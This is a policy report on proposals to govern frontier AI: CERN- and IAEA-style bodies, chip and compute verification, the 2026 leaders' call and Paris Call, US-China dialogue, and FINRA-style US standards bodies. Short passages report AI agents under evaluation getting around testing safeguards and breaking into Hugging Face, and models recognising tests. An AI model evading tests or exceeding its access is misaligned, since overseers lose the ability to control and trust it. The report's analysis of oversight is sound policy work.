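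EFAI's budget is similarly limited. If €1 billion has to last five years, EFAI can spend €200 million a year, enough for 400 people at the €500,000 per person that Juijn and colleagues allowed. Their design would cost about €10.5 billion a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to EFAI, which gets its computing separately and doesn't have to buy chips, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

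The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model is also rising, by a factor of 3.5 each year. If that continued, a fixed budget that could pay for one such model in its first year would cover less than a hundredth of one in its fifth. EFAI therefore cannot compete by building larger versions of today's models. Its founders do not seem to intend to, since they say they want to go beyond large language models. They are betting that a moderately sized laboratory can find a better method, and they expect new European companies to grow out of it.

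By the standards of Hoos and Irgens, EFAI is closer to CERN than the gigafactories are, because several countries are pooling resources for one laboratory and promising open science. But companies provide much of the money, the commitments run for five years instead of decades, and there is no treaty like the CERN convention. The founders plan to use an EU legal form, the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which lets member states run a joint project without a treaty.

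| Programme | Money | Status | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | €10 billion public, €20 billion private hoped for | Bidding opened in July 2026 | Sovereignty |
| RAISE | €107 million, plus access to gigafactories | Pilot launched in November 2025 | Competitiveness, through better science |
| IPCEI-AI | More than €10 billion | Launched in September 2026 | Competitiveness |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion, plus computing time | Launched in December 2026, laboratory due in 2027 | Sovereignty |

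None of the four has safety as its main aim, though some of their research may make AI safer, and a European laboratory with open results could help safety researchers elsewhere. Governments have also put some money directly into safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency gave £59 million to a programme that tries to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and Yoshua Bengio joined it as scientific director in 2024. The programme resembles the joint international search for provably safe designs that Hassabis wanted, but it is national and has a small fraction of the money that Europe is offering for data centres.

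## Could an agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material, and do governments want one?

An agency could probably count the chips in large data centres, but nobody can yet reliably check what another country's chips are computing. No international agency tries to do either. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification". The United States and China, home to most frontier labs, did not sign. They have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, which does not require inspectors.

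### How nuclear safeguards work

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire any, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA covers all its nuclear material. The process goes on from there:

1. The state declares what it has. It lists its nuclear material, describes every facility that handles it, and reports later changes such as imports.
2. Inspectors check the declaration. They compare the state's reports with the operators' records, count and weigh items, and take samples. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
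3. The agency looks for anything the state left out. It studies satellite images and trade records, and tests dust from surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
4. The agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. If something does not add up, it asks for explanations and more access.
5. If the state does not resolve the problem, the agency's head reports it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. The board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

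The third step became much more important after 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking the material it had declared. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States can choose whether to sign it.

The IAEA can withdraw its technical help from a state, but it cannot fine the state, force its way into a building or seize material. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection had given other governments years of warning, but they did not prevent the test.

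To give a warning in time, inspectors need to know how much material matters. The IAEA works with "significant quantities", the rough amounts from which a state might be able to make one bomb:

- 8 kilograms of plutonium
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium
- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium with lower enrichment, which a state would have to enrich further

Inspectors also need to know how soon they must detect a loss. The IAEA aims to detect missing unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. For material that needs further enrichment, it aims to do so within a year.

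### What would inspectors count?

Compute is the main candidate for inspectors to count, because developers need a lot of it to train a frontier model, and it comes from specialised chips that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Inspectors would learn little from counting model files, and data and ideas are no easier to count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Inspectors could start counting at these two companies, which is a better starting point than most arms inspectors have.

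By a rough calculation, a significant quantity of chips might be about 3,200, enough to train GPT-4 in three months. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ operations, according to the estimate used in the plan for the European laboratory. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or about 3 × 10²¹ in three months.

Unlike the 8 kilograms of plutonium, that number would change over time. The 2023 paper on international institutions cites a tenfold fall in training costs every two years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, 320 would be enough after two years, and 32, which fit in four servers, would be enough after four.

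Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could therefore give the world a few years to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can exploit. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can hope to keep a technology from a country for decades.

### What can be verified?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined how one state could check that another was following rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, without learning the other's secrets. They found six largely independent ways to do it. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify such rules, but that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested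 against somebody trying to cheat.

How much inspectors can learn depends on what they are checking.

Chip makers know how many chips they produce and who first buys them. An agency could give each chip an ID, record its owner in a register and inspect a random sample in person. It would find it much harder to track chips sold before the register began or smuggled afterwards. It would also have to count chips from any country that built its own supply chain.

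A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power and large cooling equipment. Satellite images can show the building and its power lines. But the 3,200 chips in the calculation above would need only four or five megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. A developer can also divide a training run between several sites.

To inspect training runs, an agency would have to learn what the chips are doing, which is difficult. A developer could save copies of the model at intervals and keep a record of the data, and an inspector could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see if the results match. A match would show that the declared training took place, but the inspector would have to account for all the chips' time to rule out other training. Developers also now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and learn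 from the results, which looks more like ordinary use from the outside.

Instead of inspecting chips, inspectors could test the finished model's abilities. That is closer to the certification Hassabis described in April 2026. It avoids relying on outdated compute thresholds, but inspectors can only test models they are given. The International AI Safety Report also found that models have become better at recognising tests.

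These methods might make large-scale cheating risky, because a cheat would have to fool several of them at once. They still provide far less confidence than the IAEA can have about a declared stock of plutonium. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei said he did not expect a slowdown agreement with China because it would be hard to verify. The research gives no reason to doubt him about the near future, although a government that wanted such an agreement could fund the development of the missing tools.

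### Copies, thresholds and secrets

Sceptics object that software is too easy to copy. Inspectors may notice a theft of plutonium because some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Supporters of inspection reply that a thief still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies or train a successor. This reply is strong if the danger comes from large-scale use by a rival state, but weak if a criminal group needs only one copy to help with a biological weapon. Inspection would therefore have to come with good security at the labs.

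Thresholds can be lowered as training becomes more efficient. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the AI race, proposed monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That threshold would cover even the four servers but, like the falling limit proposed for MAGIC, it would also subject universities and ordinary companies to monitoring.

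Secrecy may be the hardest problem, because a lab's training methods are worth billions and its data centre may also serve an army. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem by agreeing in advance where they may go and what they may measure. For AI, engineers could design a device that reports only whether a rule has been kept. Each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device and could not use it to spy.

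The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States and China keep theirs, and they accept inspection only at facilities they have offered. An AI agency that exempted American and Chinese labs would miss most frontier development, but inspecting those labs would require the two countries to accept more than the IAEA asks of them.

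The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent on this point. It applies the same rules to all its members, including the United States and China, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none has. So great powers sometimes let foreigners inspect their industry. But the United States and China accepted these inspections for a weapon that most armies no longer wanted, and both countries want AI very much.

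### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments discussed AI at four summits between 2023 and early 2026 without creating an inspectorate. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and to say how they would avoid them, but the companies set these limits themselves.

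About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain and the United States refused. Britain said the text did not give enough practical clarity on global governance or deal enough with national security. The two governments may have refused for different reasons, since a government could object to the declaration because it wanted stronger oversight or because it wanted none.

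India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, marking a return to the broad agreement at Bletchley, but the declaration relied on voluntary measures and committed countries to little.

The summits did produce some expertise in testing models. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and others followed. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco to run joint tests and compare methods. The members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU.

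In 2025 Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' international network also dropped the word, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is accurate, since the network's members develop ways to measure AI and do not enforce rules.

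### What Washington and Beijing wanted

The Trump administration has consistently opposed international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", and he repeated the point in New Delhi. In line with this position, the United States voted in February 2026 against appointing the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel can only write reports.

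China favours international institutions, at least in principle. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with the city as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at the following year's conference, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

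Neither position amounts to support for an inspectorate. China can back an organisation that sets standards and trains officials without letting foreigners into its data centres. Comparing only the two countries' speeches about global governance can exaggerate the gap between them. An offer to open a lab to the other country would be a better test, and neither has made one.

### The joint statement of September 2026

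The strongest official call for something like an IAEA for AI was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, in the week of the UN General Assembly. The Dutch government released it the next day. According to the text, the leaders behind it were responding to recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. That summer's break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation at OpenAI fits that description.

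The leaders addressed one demand each to companies, governments and the members of the UN:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model. Qualified independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
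- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third demand goes well beyond anything in the summit declarations, but it is worded cautiously. The leaders called on UN members only to explore creating a new institution. An institution that can "enable verification" might send inspectors, or it might just publish methods that states use to check each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarised the proposed institution as a body to verify compliance, which is a natural reading but stronger than the wording requires.

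The first demand is for mandatory testing, which the leaders list among the things for companies to develop, but testing is mandatory only if somebody with authority requires it. The signatories could require it in their own countries without waiting for anyone else. The EU already has rules for the most capable models on its market. Most of the other signatories would be regulating models from abroad.

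The most original part of the proposal is the trigger. Hassabis had never said clearly what would make his IAEA-style body act. The signatories based the trigger on a model's abilities rather than on compute, which avoids the problem that the number of chips needed is shrinking. Crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting, which rival powers might accept, rather than an automatic penalty. Someone would still have to decide that a model had crossed the threshold, and would need access to the model while it was still inside a company. The text doesn't specify who would do this, who would pay for the institution or how its members would vote.

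**Who signed.** The list on the Finnish page has leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission:

| Region | Signatories on the Finnish list |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | European Commission, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
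| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| Americas | Canada |

Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the Dutch release a day later. The statement was open to further endorsements, which probably explains the difference.

Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important countries that did not sign. No signatory could order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek to open its main laboratory to inspectors, because none of them is headquartered in a country that signed.

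The signatories still have some leverage. They include rich markets that AI companies want to sell to, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the world's largest data centres. They also include the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes a machine that every maker of advanced chips needs. Together they could bargain by controlling access to their customers, their electricity and ASML's machines. They did not threaten to do this, and the Dutch government would face heavy American pressure if it tried.

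A group of mostly middle-sized countries might still be a sensible place to begin, because they have reason to fear systems that they neither build nor control. But they would have to bring in the other countries, which the 2023 paper identified as the difficulty in starting with a like-minded group. Those countries include the only two whose membership would make inspection worth much.

The institution in the statement clearly resembles the body Hassabis had called for since 2023, but the leaders cite warnings from "leading scientists and executives" without naming anyone. Many people had made the comparison with the IAEA by then, and that summer's incidents gave governments their own reason to want such a body.

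### What followed by December

The day after the Dutch release, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed building systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify what others were doing.

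Amodei's proposal is more modest than a general inspectorate but may be harder to check. Biological weapons already pose this problem, since the treaty banning them has no inspectors. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed that week's calls for coordination and added that the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

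#### The Paris Call

France organised the next step on 9 November, when President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Some signed a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, published in full in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text cites the September statement and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards and a public collection of test methods and results.

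The companies also promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it, which matters because a dangerous model might never reach the public. They were more careful about outside testing, agreeing to support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outsiders little access could keep that promise without changing anything.

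Britain, France and Japan, three of the large countries that had stayed out in September, signed the Call. It dropped the proposal for a new institution. Under the Call, companies would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and governments would explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. Asking for less seems to have helped governments gain signatures.

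The Dutch page lists nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies, adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but omit Google, Meta, the United States and China, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power. It sets no shared limits on risk, so an inspector would have had no common rule to check.

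#### The United States and China

Two days after the Security Council meeting, Trump received Xi at the White House. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The US calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and China calls it the AI Dialogue, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

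This is a change from a year earlier, when Washington was mainly telling the UN what it would not accept. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. But according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

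The channel is more like the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents than like safeguards. States adopted that convention through the IAEA within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it obliges a state to warn others when radiation might cross its borders. Such a rule is useful because even rivals want to know about an accident. But it depends on the state that had the accident to report it, and the Soviet Union at first said nothing about Chernobyl.

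The channel is also much less developed than that convention. Shortly before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology and would not allow it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", but Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) quotes him, in Turkish, as opposing "globalist regulation". If he said "globalist",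 he left room for strong American rules and perhaps for deals with China. He would reject the institution in the September statement under either version.

Bessent then announced that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An outsider would find the new agreement almost impossible to verify, because no satellite can show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

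The two countries' dealings over chips show how far they are from an IAEA-style bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for inspection, and several AI proposals would offer chips in the same way. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. He said China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own supply, and he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for inspection, and inspectors will no longer be able to rely on the records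 of Nvidia and TSMC.

#### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he would use the position to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

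The plan's main advantage over the September statement and the Paris Call is that the G20 includes both the United States and China. Their membership is also the main obstacle, because the G20 normally works by consensus and either country could weaken the text. The group also has no inspectors or permanent staff. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a report by *Politico*, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

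Burnham's government intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, although some members of parliament want stronger national oversight now, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback is that a British law could give inspectors powers over companies in Britain, including Google DeepMind in London, within a year or two, whereas the compact may give nobody any powers. Trump and Xi will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before Britain takes over the G20 presidency.

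### The closest thing to an inspectorate

Among existing bodies, the EU's AI Office has the legal powers closest to those of an AI inspectorate. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model and ask for access to its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power the IAEA lacks.

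Britain's AI Security Institute is technically stronger, having tested frontier models before release for several years. It has no legal right to test them and depends on agreements with the companies. The international network links such institutes in ten jurisdictions but has no inspectors of its own.

| Power | IAEA | EU AI Office | British institute | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
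| Legal right of access | Yes, under agreements with states | Yes, for models on the EU market | No | No |
| Tests or measurements of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Joint exercises by members |
| Counts of material or chips | Yes | No | No | No |
| Searches for undeclared work | Yes, within limits | Limited | No | No |
| Penalties | No, refers cases to the Security Council | Fines, and can have models withdrawn from sale | No | No |
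| Authority over the United States and China | Only at facilities they offer | Only over companies that sell in the EU | No | No |

The AI Office lacks the powers that would matter most in a race between states. It does not count chips or inspect foreign data centres, and the AI Act does not apply to military systems. If a company in California or Hangzhou trained a dangerous model for its own government and never offered it in Europe, the office would have no authority over it.

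In April 2026, Hassabis suggested that national institutes do the testing and an international body act on their results. Most of the institutes he would need already exist. To turn them into an inspectorate, governments would have to give them a legal right to see unreleased models, agree on common limits, and decide where to send a case when a lab breaks those limits. Nuclear cases go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

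## How does the US-led standards body of 2026 differ from the earlier proposals, and what became of it?

Hassabis's July 2026 framework avoids the vetoes at the UN because it needs only one government to act. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most capable AI models before release. The plan covers many more practical questions than anything he had said about a CERN, an IAEA or an IPCC for AI, mainly because it leaves agreement between countries for later. No such body existed by early December. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, while the leading bills in Congress would give the work to a federal regulator.

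### The events of June 2026

The Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone until the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders. An executive order at the start of June set out a voluntary system for reviewing models. Later that month the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Axios reported that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules to follow.

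To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public in early July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

Hassabis called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". That treatment helps explain why officials in Washington were ready to listen in July, but the idea of a standards body was older. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing in April that the government copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American brokerage firms. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other labs and European officials before he published anything.

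### Google's paper of 25 June

Google published its own plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), three weeks before Hassabis's essay. The plan proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), a private, industry-funded body that would write and enforce rules for frontier labs under the supervision of a government agency such as the Commerce Department. Independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances.

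FARO's first task would be modest. Each lab would publish its own safety policy, and an independent auditor would check once a year whether the lab had followed it. The lab could deal with any problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. The lab would also declare to FARO that it had kept to its policy before releasing a substantially new model. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary when he introduced the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

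A lab with a weak policy could pass such an audit by following that policy. Google expects auditors to examine the models themselves later, once FARO has common standards to apply. The first test for membership is whether a company has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. FARO or a government standards agency would replace this with a test based on whether a model could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon of mass destruction.

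The 30-day review and the power to coordinate a slowdown come from Hassabis's essay. Neither is in Google's chapter on frontier AI, although some commentators have credited the review to Google. Google and Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, agreed on the kind of institution they wanted but not on where it should start.

The paper treats everyday AI separately. Google mostly wants to use or amend existing law there, with some new rules, such as protections for children who use chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide which problems deserve a special regulator. The objection also applies to Hassabis's framework, since his standards body would cover weapons risks and deception but not jobs or privacy.

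### How the standards body would work

Hassabis modelled the standards body on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for its member financial firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can add or delete rules. A firm that disputes a decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organisation, and Thomas notes that Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

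In the 2026 framework, Hassabis would apply the idea to AI in stages:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reaches certain thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share these models with the body for review, up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also looks for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's own research centres, help with tests that bear on national security.
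4. If a critical weakness turns up after release, the lab and the body work on it together.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can offer it in the United States.

The labs would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train a model to pass them. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. It would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and fund safety research adequately. Models below the frontier, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

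Hassabis gave the period as "up to 30 days", so a lab could hand over a model a week before launch and still comply. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period instead as at least 30 days. In the voluntary stage, a lab could also release a model that had done badly.

The body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis gives this half a sentence and does not explain who would make that decision, what the labs would have to stop doing or what would happen to one that carried on. Still, the idea fills a gap in the conditional offer of a pause that he made at Davos, because a body to which all the big labs belonged could at least ask them all to slow down at the same time.

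### The eight questions again

The framework does much better on the eight questions than the IAEA-style body, the nearest of his earlier proposals:

| Question | IAEA-style body, by June 2026 | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Given | Given: write tests for frontier models and run them |
| Members | Hinted at | Hinted at: labs qualify through benchmarks, independent experts and open-source representatives sit on the board, no voting rules |
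| Legal basis | Absent | Hinted at: a federally overseen body, no statute or supervising agency named |
| Funding | Absent | Given: mostly from industry |
| Powers | Hinted at | Given: none over releases at first, later a required pass for the US market |
| Trigger | Hinted at | Given: a model reaches the benchmark thresholds |
| Compliance | Hinted at | Hinted at: secret tests and outside auditors |
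| Existing labs | Hinted at | Given: they carry on, pay and submit their models |

The 2026 framework answers every question in the table, and five of its answers are clear enough for a government to accept or reject, compared with one for the IAEA-style body. The table makes the framework look slightly better than it is because it leaves out the slowdown, for which Hassabis gives no trigger beyond necessity. He also names no budget, although he wants the body to have enough computing power for large-scale testing and to compete with the labs for staff.

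He told Axios that most of the board would be independent, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. In the essay itself, he does not promise an independent majority.

### What happened to the international part

Hassabis does not mention CERN, the IAEA or the IPCC in the essay. He turns to other countries near the end, writing that the American effort would be a strong starting point for shared standards and would "ideally" lead the international community to agree on how to manage the worst risks. He does not say which country, meeting or organisation would take this step.

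The US-led plan keeps the tests he had proposed in April, but one American body would now do the work he had then divided between national institutes and an international agency. The plan drops the shared laboratory from his CERN proposal, leaving only a closing appeal to bring "the best minds together".

He may have proposed what he thought was achievable. The Trump administration had told the UN that it rejected global governance of AI, so a plan that began with an international agency would have failed in Washington. But an American body can do little about the race between countries, which was a major reason he wanted international institutions.

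Google explains more clearly how national rules might spread. Governments would sign reciprocity agreements, under which a model that FARO had verified would also count as verified in the other country. Thomas regards this as the lasting solution, with each country testing its own firms' models and accepting the others' approvals. It could work between the United States and Britain, whose institutes already test models together. An agreement with China would raise the problem of verification again, because Washington would have to trust Chinese tests of Chinese models.

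### What Amodei and Altman wanted

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, also published plans that summer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. They disagreed about who should have the final say.

Amodei proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model's release from the day the agency opened. Hassabis would wait to grant that power until the tests had been shown to work. Amodei's agency could stop a dangerous model sooner, but it might also block harmless ones on the basis of unproven tests.

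Altman kept the comparison with the IAEA that Hassabis had dropped. In the *Financial Times* he called for a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and offer those that complied access to frontier models and markets. This is much like the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Altman's version depends on American models being much better than those available elsewhere, but in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems.

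Within the United States, OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would strengthen an existing testing institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would also turn the frontier AI rules of states such as California and New York into federal law that would override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

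### Would the labs control their own regulator?

FINRA has a mixed record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules properly. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA never used the label in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it.

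Thomas would add several protections beyond an independent majority on the board, which FINRA already has, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. New independent governors would need the support of both the industry's governors and the existing independent ones. The supervising agency, not the body, would decide which companies had to join, because established labs would gain from setting the membership rules to suit themselves. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so that no single lab could threaten to withhold its share.

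In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further. They compare labs that fund their own testers with banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They would use no industry money to decide what "safe" means. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment, and outside institutions would do the evaluations. This protects the standards better than Thomas's plan, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards every year, and the paper does not name a donor.

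Smaller companies worry that a demanding certification process could help Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep competitors out, because those companies already employ the lawyers and security teams it requires. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier addresses much of this concern, but it does not help a startup whose models are about to reach the frontier, or an open-source developer with a very good model and no legal team.

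A government regulator would avoid some of these conflicts of interest. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but doubts it would let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost. A private board might also be harder for a president to control than an agency, if only the board itself can remove its members. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

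### Would it have any teeth?

Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, according to Kahn. Hassabis says only that the tests should be effective and robust before reviews become mandatory. He does not say who would judge that, and the labs might have reason to find the tests inadequate for as long as possible.

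Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of all the proposals, and suggests that examiners audit each lab and settle most disputes without a formal hearing. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervising agency could impose large fines or suspend a model for serious violations. Thomas expects labs to support enforcement against one another, since each wants its rivals to bear the same costs. That is plausible when only one lab finds a rule expensive, but labs have little reason to want a rule enforced if it slows all of them down.

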